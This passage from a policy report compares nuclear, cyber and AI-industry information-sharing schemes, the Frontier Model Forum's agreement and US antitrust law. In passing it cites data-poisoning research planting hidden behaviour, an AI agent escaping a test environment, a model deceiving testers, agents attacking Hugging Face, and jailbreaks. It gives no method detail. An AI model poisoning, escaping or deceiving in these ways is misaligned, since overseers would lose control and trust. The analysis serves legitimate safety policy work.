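In December 1985 INPO found that the plant's performance was still declining. Its inspectors listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of which involved staff performance. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric's chairman, Lee Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until Everett himself acknowledged the need for change.

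The NRC was less consistent. In its annual report in June 1986, it praised Peach Bottom's staff as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety. In the same month it fined the company $200,000, twice the original amount, because of the company's record. In July it told a congressional committee that the plant was one of the ten most hazardous in the country.

On March 31, 1987, fourteen months after Pate's letter, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls.

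INPO returned in October and found little sign that the company had held its senior managers to account. In one control room, 22 of the 23 drawings that inspectors checked were out of date, a problem INPO traced back to 1980. In January 1988 Pate criticized the company's reorganization plan for leaving mostly the same managers in charge. The company's president resigned in February, and Everett retired in April. TMIA attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

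INPO identified the problem more than a year before the shutdown and told the right person, but the company did not reform. A bad grade and a higher insurance premium may not have been enough to persuade it. Press reports put the total cost of the shutdown at about $250 million. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that a company saves $20 million a year by putting off reform, and that a bad grade adds $2 million to its insurance. It will put off reform as long as it thinks the yearly chance of a shutdown is below (20 − 2)/250, or 7.2 percent. INPO could have threatened to expel the company, which would have put its insurance at risk, but TMIA records no such threat.

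When Pate intervened a second time, the plant had been shut for nine months and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it, so its directors could no longer ignore him. The two executives might have lost their jobs because of the shutdown alone, so TMIA's account probably gives INPO too much credit. INPO did contribute, however. The NRC could close a plant, but a fellow professional who had spent years inspecting plants could more credibly say that the chairman's own management was the problem.

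The case also put pressure on INPO's confidentiality. Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, spent months trying to persuade Philadelphia Electric to hand over information about recent investigations. In September 1988 the state ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, then agreed the next February to give the state access to confidential material. Managers may answer more frankly under a private grading system, but after a serious failure the people who live nearby have a strong claim to see what the inspectors knew.

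### How cyber defenders exchange warnings

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a clearing house for firms in one industry, such as banking, electricity or health care. The US government began encouraging industries to form them in 1998, and banks opened one the next year. A bank that receives an email with a malicious attachment can send the ISAC the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. The ISAC's staff remove the bank's name if it wishes and pass on the warning so that other banks can block the same email before anyone opens it.

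Many ISACs mark their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on:

| Label | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gave it |
| Amber + strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
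| Clear | Anyone |

The labels limit who may see a warning but not how recipients may use it, so an AI developer could still use a jailbreak marked amber to train a better product. The labels have no legal force by themselves, but a member that ignores them risks losing the other members' trust or its membership.

Firms also worried that sharing could get them sued. The antitrust agencies tried to calm fears about sharing information on cyber threats in a 2014 statement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects firms from some lawsuits when they share such information with each other or the government. Sharing under the Act is voluntary and covers "indicators" (technical details that help to identify an attack or a vulnerability) and measures for defending against them.

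The Act also led to a government exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has run it since 2016. Participants' computers send indicators to CISA, which distributes them to other participants in real time. The service is free. CISA needs a company's consent before it reveals the company's identity to other federal agencies.

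### Why the government's exchange shrank

The DHS inspector general has reviewed the exchange several times. DHS OIG (2022) found that participation had grown but that the quality of the information had improved little. It blamed the small number of participants who contributed, delays in receiving technical standards, and a shortage of CISA staff.

By the next review, in September 2024, participation had also fallen. The Record reports that the number of participants dropped from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. CISA blamed part of that drop on a federal agency that had stopped contributing. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency, which the review did not name, had raised concerns about the program. The inspector general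 also criticized CISA's lack of outreach.

DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the figures for each year:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
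| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2021 the exchange lost half its participants, but the volume of indicators shared fell by only 18 percent. In 2022 it lost a tenth of the remaining participants, including a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators, and volume fell by 92 percent. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied more than 80 percent of the indicators available to federal agencies and the public. All the other participants together contributed less than 2.3 million, about half the total for 2018.

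The pattern suggests that most participants received warnings but shared few or none. The number of warnings shared doesn't measure their value, however. One warning about an attack in progress may be more useful than a million stale internet addresses, which attackers can easily change. ISACs can also connect to the exchange, so the number of participants may understate how many firms it reaches. The ten participants who answered the inspector general's latest questions found the exchange useful, but another 125 did not reply, and satisfied participants were probably more likely to answer.

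The law behind the exchange is also unstable. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the Act lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. Congress then extended it to September 30 and later to December 11, 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

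MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a defense bill, passed by the House, that would extend the Act through 2035. In November, thirty-five business associations asked Congress to keep that provision in the final bill. On November 23, Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, reported in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) that the Act would expire again in 18 days.

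Such deadlines matter even if Congress always extends the law in the end. A company that sets up a sharing program has to pay for staff, software and legal advice, and it may hesitate if its protection could disappear within months. CISA officials told the inspector general that they expected the number of indicators to fall if the Act expired. They would then reconsider whether the exchange was worth its running costs of about $1 million a month.

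### Why INPO could demand more

INPO sends inspectors into its members' plants, so it does not depend on members to volunteer everything that matters. Inspections also make withholding much easier to detect, whereas CISA's exchange receives only the information that participants choose to send.

The exchange also lets participants receive warnings without contributing. A reciprocity rule would discourage this, but it would also hurt participants such as a small water company with no security staff, which has little to report and may need the warnings most. The rule would be fairer among frontier developers, because they all have security teams.

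INPO's members also have better reasons to accept penalties. Suppose each of 50 operators could spend 20 on safety and cut the yearly chance of an accident at its own plant by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost its owner 10,000 and each of the other operators 1,000. An operator that acts alone spends 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10, so it does nothing. If all 50 spend the money, each avoids

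0.001 × 10,000 + 49 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 59

and comes out 39 ahead. Each operator will therefore vote for a body that makes everyone spend the money, including itself.

Now suppose an accident costs each of the others only 100. If everyone spends 20, each avoids an expected loss of only 14.9, so nobody wants the rule. Cyber defenders are probably closer to this case. A theft at one bank somewhat harms confidence in other banks, but it may also send them new customers.

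AI developers seem to fall somewhere between nuclear operators and cyber defenders. A disaster at one developer could bring strict regulation for all of them, but they compete for customers much more directly than utilities did. There are also few of them. With six firms and the other numbers unchanged, compulsory spending pays only if an accident costs each of the other firms more than 2,000, a fifth of what it costs the firm where it happens. An accident that ruined one developer and sent its customers to the rest might not cost them that much.

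INPO may depend less on a lack of competition today than it did at first. Some American plants have sold power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and their owners have stayed in INPO. But unlike buyers of AI models, buyers of electricity don't choose between reactors by their features, so operators still give up little advantage when they explain how they run a plant safely.

The comparison is limited because INPO has only a few dozen members with similar reactors, while CISA's exchange is open to hospitals, cities, software firms and foreign governments. INPO might not have done better with such a varied membership. Its members also faced a regulator that could close their plants, whereas participants in CISA's exchange face no comparable penalty for ignoring a warning or failing to send one.

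### The AI-ISAC that the government proposed

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). DHS would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The centre would share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", such as banking, health care and energy.

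There was no public sign by late November 2026 that the AI-ISAC had opened. The government had instead launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI models. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House announced it in July. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. They work with AI developers and infrastructure operators to check reported vulnerabilities, remove duplicates, decide which to fix first and distribute repairs. Participation is voluntary.

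Frontier developers may well take part in Gold Eagle. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes an arrangement between leading AI developers and providers of essential services, but *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House did not name the companies when it announced the project. Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models find in other software, such as a bank's payment system. Even if every developer joins, one that finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model would still need somewhere else to send it.

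Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 Act. In a July letter, industry associations said the administration had made clear that the project was "fundamentally at risk" without the Act's protections. The associations had a reason to stress the danger, because they wanted Congress to extend the Act. But companies would probably share less if they could be sued for doing so.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that the planned AI-ISAC would serve industries that use AI but leave out the companies that build the most capable models. They propose a membership of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the largest cloud companies and four national security bodies. The government would warn developers about foreign hackers and unpublished software flaws, and the developers would report attacks on their systems.

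Data poisoning shows why such an exchange could be useful. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Developers collect much of their training data from the same public websites, so documents planted to corrupt one company's model could easily end up in another's training data. A developer that found them could warn its rivals at little cost to itself and spare them an expensive mistake. Gekker and colleagues similarly favour giving AI companies access to classified information about threats, because hostile states can mount attacks that no company could handle alone.

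Banerjee and Aarne may overstate how clearly the plan excludes AI developers. Information technology is already one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors, and an AI developer could plausibly belong to it. Designating AI as a separate sector would settle the matter. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal that would make CISA responsible for protecting AI models and data centres. But CISA's role in AI policy is uncertain. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was missing from a new White House group on AI, and that experts thought this could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators.

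A wider membership would not solve the legal problem. Banerjee and Aarne note that existing antitrust protections may not cover warnings about attacks such as data poisoning, and they want DHS to create a safe harbour for these warnings. The 2015 Act is about cyber threats and security vulnerabilities, such as a stolen password. It is a poor fit for a developer's discovery that its own model has learned to deceive testers, with no attacker involved. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but that alone would not protect such findings.

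## The Frontier Model Forum's exchange among six AI developers

Six AI developers have agreed to share safety-relevant information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The Forum acts as a clearing house, and its rules restrict what members may do with each other's findings. The Forum says the exchange has already made members' models safer. But it has published neither the agreement nor any count of what members have shared, so outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works.

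Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation, in which members' experts and lawyers worked out what rivals could share and what legal protection they needed. During this time the Forum practised on material that members had already published, alerting researchers at other firms to several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and to OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models.

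### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorized access to it, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Some accidents may not fit any of these categories, such as when an AI agent escapes from a test environment through a badly configured network. The agent's hacking skill is a capability of concern, but the configuration error is a fault in the developer's procedures rather than in its model, so the agreement may not cover it. Other developers could easily make the same mistake.

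A recipient may use what it learns in nine ways, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Learn to recognize attackers and their methods |
| Safe development | Change its training to fix known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests that reveal safety and security risks |
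| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study how to develop and test models responsibly |
| Safety guidance | Write internal safety policies |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, break-ins and unusual behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

These rules go further than the cyber defenders' Traffic Light Protocol, which doesn't restrict how recipients use information, but they would be hard to enforce. A member may use shared findings to create training data, as long as the training fixes a safety gap. If company A sends company B 500 jailbreaks, B may train its model to resist them. The same training might also make B's model better at following complicated instructions, and A could not tell whether B had intended this.

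It is even harder to restrict how developers use warnings about capabilities. If developer A reports that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack without help, developer B might speed up its own work, and nobody could prove that the warning was the reason.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not said how these systems work, so it is unclear whether the Forum removes the sender's name, as ISACs do on request, or how many people at each company can read a report. The Forum says, though, that the exchange brings together the teams that work directly on these risks, which suggests access is fairly limited.

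### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum wants governments to treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate activities. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that produces attack code. Telling the other members about it is information sharing, which is usually voluntary and happens before any harm. If a criminal uses the jailbreak to shut down a hospital's computers, the law may require the developer to notify a government body, which is incident reporting. Incident response includes closing the criminal's account, blocking the prompt and finding out what went wrong.

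The Forum argues that governments should define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near misses and other early warnings mostly to voluntary sharing. If the definition is too broad, officials will receive so many minor reports that they may miss the serious ones, and if it is too vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. The Forum also objects to short deadlines that require companies to explain an incident before they may know its cause, because this leads to unreliable reports.

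These arguments are reasonable, but they leave the reporting of near misses to an exchange that has no equivalent of the waiver that encourages pilots to report to NASA. A developer could decide that an event was too minor to report to the government and then not tell its rivals either.

### What the Forum says the exchange has achieved

The Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three public documents about the exchange, including the original announcement and the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.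 These materials cover cyber and biological risks.

The third document, the Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026, is slightly more definite. It says that shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but gives no examples.

Both accounts come from the Forum itself, and no independent body has confirmed them. They also leave out most of what an outsider would need to know:

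- how many findings members shared
- how many of the six contributed
- how long companies waited before sharing
- how often a finding exposed a flaw in another member's model
- how many of those flaws the recipients repaired.

The Forum's claims would be true if all six companies had sent jailbreaks every week, but they might also be true if two had each sent one large collection and the other four had sent nothing. The US government's exchange of cyber warnings looks worse than the Forum's partly because an inspector general has published figures for it.

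Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that exchanges should focus on "signal rather than volume" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He has a point, because a company could send thousands of trivial jailbreaks to look cooperative. But the Forum could publish better measures than volume. It could report, for example, that five of the six members had contributed that year, or that the typical finding reached other members within ten days. Neither figure would reveal much about any one company's models.

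The exchange also seems to have grown little. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May that it was working on this. Meserole still counted six members in June. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* included no newer report on the exchange and no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta. There was no public sign of either by late November.

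### Why rivals cooperated against distillation

The best independent evidence that members use the exchange concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation is copying a competitor's model this way without permission.

In April 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy AI models. The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

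The companies wanted to detect distillation, identify who was responsible and stop them. Pooling information could help because copying a model this way takes a very large number of answers, and a copier might spread its requests over many accounts at several companies so that no single company notices anything unusual. By comparing suspicious accounts, the companies may find that one customer is behind them all. A copier that loses its accounts at one company may also move to another, and the first company could warn the second before that happens.

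The companies had been raising the issue publicly since February. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was still extracting results from American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Google said it had seen more attempts to copy its models. The Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation on February 23, the same day as Anthropic's accusation.

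Meserole argues for stopping distillation on safety grounds, because a distilled copy can acquire the original model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer then releases it openly, anyone can use it to plan an attack, and no company can block their requests. The danger is plausible, but its size is uncertain. By April, none of the three American companies had provided evidence of how much Chinese progress depended on distillation.

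The commercial motive is clearer. According to an unnamed source in the Hindustan Times report, US officials estimated that distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the effort mainly as a way to protect American companies from cheaper Chinese rivals.

This motive makes information about distillation unusually easy to share. In the sharing game at the start, sending a finding lowered the sender's payoff by 2 and benefited only the recipient. Suppose instead that a warning helps a rival block a copier whose cheap model would have taken customers worth 3 from the sender. The sender then gains 3 − 2 = 1 even if it receives nothing in return. It doesn't need a third party to make its rival reciprocate, though it may still need one to organize the exchange and reduce legal risk.

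Warning others about distillation is also less embarrassing for a company than sharing a jailbreak, which reveals a weakness in its own product. The company is the victim of distillation, and its warning mostly reveals what the copier did. The distillation exchange therefore shows that rivals will use the Forum against a common opponent, but it is weak evidence that they will share findings that mainly help each other.

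Sharing information about distillation makes the rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security less clear. Blocking someone who copies a model through distillation counts as threat detection, but it also protects the members' prices. Some merchant guilds similarly went from protecting their members' property to preventing competition. Uncertainty about antitrust law has reportedly kept the companies from sharing more about distillation.

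### What outsiders cannot check

The Forum has not published the text of its agreement. Its public documents mention no reciprocity rule, no penalty for withholding a finding and no inspection to check whether members have shared everything they should. The agreement could contain such terms, but strict ones seem unlikely because the Forum describes it as voluntary. Meserole calls it a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the terms of membership. If so, a company might be able to leave the exchange but stay in the Forum.

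A penalty could deter withholding even if members were seldom caught. Suppose that each of the six companies has one finding per round, and that sharing it loses the sender 2 units of benefit but gains each of the other five 5 units. If everyone shares, each company gains 5 × 5 − 2 = 23 per round. A company that withholds avoids the loss of 2. If the others catch it and exclude it for good, it loses all its future gains, which at a discount factor of 0.9 are worth 23 × 0.9/0.1 = 207. A company therefore does better by sharing if the chance of being caught is more than 2/207, or about 1 percent.

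With only two companies, the chance had to be at least 7.4 percent. Exclusion is a bigger threat in a pool of six because each member has more to lose. This advantage disappears if the sender's loss from sharing grows with the number of recipients, as it might if each extra rival that reads a report could misuse it. If the sender loses 2 per recipient, it loses 10 in total and the required chance is again 7.4 percent. The true figure is probably between the one for a fixed loss and 7.4 percent.

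But without a penalty, a company that withholds a finding saves the 2 and keeps receiving other members' findings, even if they notice. Its researchers may still want to share, and it may worry about annoying the other members, but these incentives will be weakest for the most embarrassing findings.

Earlier promises by AI companies have had similar problems. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments that included sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria. The scores were based only on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024, before the Forum's agreement.

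The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, compared with an average of 53 percent for all 16 companies. This doesn't show that the Forum improved their behaviour, because all six were also among the first seven companies to make the commitments and may have been more willing to cooperate from the start. A low score could also mean that a company had kept a promise without publishing the evidence. For instance, Meta scored zero for protecting its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies may have good reasons to keep details of their security secret, but a rival would want to know those details before deciding whether to send Meta a dangerous finding.

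Wang and colleagues criticize the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments. They suggest that companies publish a report within six months on what they have done to keep each one. The Forum's updates describe such steps only for the group as a whole, so no member has to account for its own conduct. The Forum's public record doesn't show whether it has real power over its members or mainly gives them good publicity.

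The Forum responds to some of these doubts by saying that it deliberately keeps its exchange narrow. It argues that a vague mandate would send recipients too many reports of little value, while some important findings would go unshared because nobody was responsible for receiving them. A short list of serious risks lets specialists exchange what they need and makes members more likely to keep taking part. The US government's cyber exchange supports this argument to some extent, since it distributed millions of technical indicators while most of its participants left.

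Meserole also advises policymakers to strengthen existing channels before they build new ones. This would often be faster, but the Forum runs one of those channels and would benefit if policymakers followed the advice.

However, a narrow exchange can still be checked, and a short list of topics makes it easier to specify what members must share. For example, the Forum could require members to share, within two weeks, every jailbreak that scores above a certain level on its draft severity scale. An inspector could then compare each company's internal list of jailbreaks with what it had sent. Companies might understate the severity of their own flaws, as Argentine banks misrated their borrowers, so the inspector would have to rate a sample independently. The inspector could work for the Forum or for an outside body, perhaps one like the separate standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic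 plan to create, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Developers outside the Forum and the Paris call

The Forum's members do not include several developers of advanced models, among them xAI, France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere and every Chinese company. Models from non-members can have the same flaws as those from members. In Anthropic's tests, the Claude Fable 5 exploit was reproduced by Kimi K2.7, a model from Moonshot, which is one of the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation. American developers that cooperate against Chinese rivals will probably find it harder to warn those rivals about a shared flaw.

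On November 9, 2026, a broader group publicly committed to the Paris call, which France led. The call commits governments and companies to cooperate on evaluating models, on responsibility for harm, and on sharing information and early warnings. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies as signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The call remained open to new signatories, which probably explains most of the difference.

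Only three of the Forum's members, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, appear on either list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. The listed companies from outside the Forum include Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

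The call covers some events that the Forum's three categories may miss. Its signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, and in sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks, failures to control AI systems and early signs of serious harm. This would apply between companies, between governments, and between the two. A company attacked by another company's agents could therefore take part even if it built no frontier models.

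But the signatories of the Paris call have not set up a channel for these warnings. They agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The call has no rules on confidentiality or on how recipients may use what they learn. By contrast, a Forum member with a new jailbreak could send it to the other five members under an existing agreement.

The call is also non-binding. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a professor of law and technology at the University of Ottawa, who supports the call's content but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the French group CeSIA. The published versions also differ on how urgently the signatories want to check each other's claims.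 The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

In the call, the governments committed to offering confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could help when a developer finds a dangerous flaw and tells nobody, a problem the Forum has not visibly addressed, because the developer's own employees may be the only people who know.

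## Antitrust law: when a third party makes an exchange lawful

Under US antitrust law, competitors can usually exchange technical warnings, but exchanging prices or plans is much riskier. A third party can reduce this risk by combining the competitors' data and hiding who supplied it. But it can't make a forbidden agreement lawful, and in two recent cases the US government accused the intermediary itself of helping rivals to collude. AI developers can probably share jailbreaks under current law, but they would probably need an exemption from Congress before agreeing on when to release their models.

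### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids separate firms from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices, as illegal per se, whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). Section 1 doesn't prevent a firm from deciding alone to delay its own product, because the firm has made no agreement.

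An exchange of information can break antitrust law even if nobody agrees on a price. In *Todd v. Exxon*, decided in 2001, an employee claimed that oil companies had kept salaries down by exchanging pay data through a consultant. A federal appeals court applied the rule of reason and let her case go ahead. It considered how recent and detailed the data were, whether the public could see them, and whether firms in the market could easily coordinate. The kind of data also matters, because a rival's planned prices are far more useful to a cartel than a description of a technical fault.

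Fresh, detailed data help a cartel by making cheating easier to notice, just as a good record-keeper would help developers share jailbreaks. Suppose two chicken producers each earn 3 a month if both keep prices high, and nothing if they compete. A producer that secretly undercuts the other earns 5 that month, and the other loses 2. These are the payoffs of the sharing game, so at a discount factor of 0.9, high prices last only if each producer has at least a 7.4 percent chance of noticing when the other cheats. The cartel collapses if the chance is 5 percent, but a weekly report on both firms' sales could raise the chance to 90 percent and keep the cartel together.

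### The old safety zone for surveys

For about 30 years, firms had official advice on how to use a third party safely. In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if it met these conditions:

- A third party ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
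- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25 percent of any statistic, by weight.
- Nobody could work out a particular provider's prices or wages from the results.

Firms in other industries followed the same rules, though the statements covered only health care.

These conditions would be hard for a small pool to meet. Suppose six AI developers want to know how much the industry spends on safety testing, which is competitively sensitive because it is a cost. They spend 300, 200, 150, 150, 100 and 100, for a total of 1,000. Six firms are enough, but the largest accounts for 30 percent of the total, which is too much for the custodian to publish the total safely. The custodian might have met the condition by instead publishing the average percentage of budget that the firms spend on safety testing, with each firm weighted equally.

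The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Department officials argued that modern software can extract a lot from old or combined data, and that an intermediary can make collusion easier. The old conditions are still sensible precautions, but the agencies no longer assure firms that meeting them protects against an antitrust challenge. The conditions were stricter than a pool of safety data may need. For example, the carmakers' partnership publishes results based on only three makers, but the crash records it pools would be little use for fixing prices.

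### When the intermediary helps rivals collude

Agri Stats collects figures on prices, costs and output from meat producers and sells them reports comparing each producer with the rest. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023. According to the complaint, participating producers accounted for more than 90 percent of American broiler chicken sales and used the reports to raise prices and restrict supply. Agri Stats allegedly refused to sell the reports to meat buyers. The reports left out producers' names, but private plaintiffs in related cases claimed that producers could often tell whose figures they were reading. In May 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the government's case.

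RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company for basing its recommendations on competing landlords' private data. The software could use two rivals' rents to recommend what each should charge, without either landlord seeing the other's rents. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, any private data RealPage uses to train its software must be at least 12 months old, four times the age the old safety zone required. The company did not admit wrongdoing. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the department has also settled with four large landlords, and that in September 2026 it proposed a settlement with a fifth, Pinnacle.

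Appeals courts have reached different results on similar software for casino hotels. In August 2025 one court upheld the dismissal of a suit over hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 another revived a suit over hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs in that suit claimed that the hotels had knowingly supplied the same platform with current, private data on prices and occupancy. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a law firm's review, argues that both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. That explains much of the difference, but the Atlantic City court also considered how closely the hotels had followed the software's recommendations.

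A clearing house for AI developers could repeat RealPage's mistake even if it handled no prices. If every member told it when they planned to release their next model, and it advised each of them on timing, the members could slow down together without speaking to each other. The clearing house should therefore collect only the information it needs for safety, and let each member decide independently how to respond to a warning.

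### A jailbreak, a test result and a delay

The antitrust risk varies greatly among the things that AI developers might share or agree on.

| Example | What rivals gain | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak signature | A way to recognize and block an attack | Probably lawful |
| Test result on an unreleased model | A warning, but also news of a competitor's progress | Rule of reason, so it depends on the details |
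| Agreed release delay | Time for safety work, but also a break from competition | Possibly illegal per se |

A jailbreak signature is a pattern that a filter can use to recognize an attack, much like the malicious addresses and file fingerprints that cyber defenders exchange. The antitrust agencies said in their 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of such cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes this as a useful template for sharing information about flaws in AI models, but adds that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

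Even when the information they share is technical, companies may violate antitrust law if they agree on how to respond to it. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony as evidence that the law deters useful cooperation. If three developers learn that one customer is copying their models and each closes the account on its own, they have probably done nothing wrong. But if they agree not to serve that customer, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. A clearing house can help by passing on the evidence without recommending that anyone close the account.

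A test result on an unreleased model is harder to classify, because rivals can also learn from it how far along the developer is. A custodian could reduce the problem by sending members the test and a general warning, without the score, the model's name or its release date. In a pool of six, however, members might still guess whose model it was.

Information about a model is much less sensitive once the model is public, for the same reason that old prices are safer to share than current ones. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may explain this. Waiting until release makes sharing less useful for safety, because a warning helps most before a dangerous model comes out.

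An agreement to delay a release carries the most antitrust risk. It limits what competitors offer their customers, and courts have long treated plain agreements to restrict output as illegal per se. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competition made them careless.

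In an article on pacing agreements, the law firm Holland & Knight says that a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own schedule would be much easier to defend than a joint promise to slow down. Companies could also avoid the problem if a law ordered all of them to wait, since they would not need an agreement. The government's current review of new models before release is voluntary and lasts 30 days. Just Security notes that if several developers wanted to give officials 90 days but feared losing customers to a faster rival, they might not be able to agree to the longer review without antitrust risk.

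### Project Glasswing

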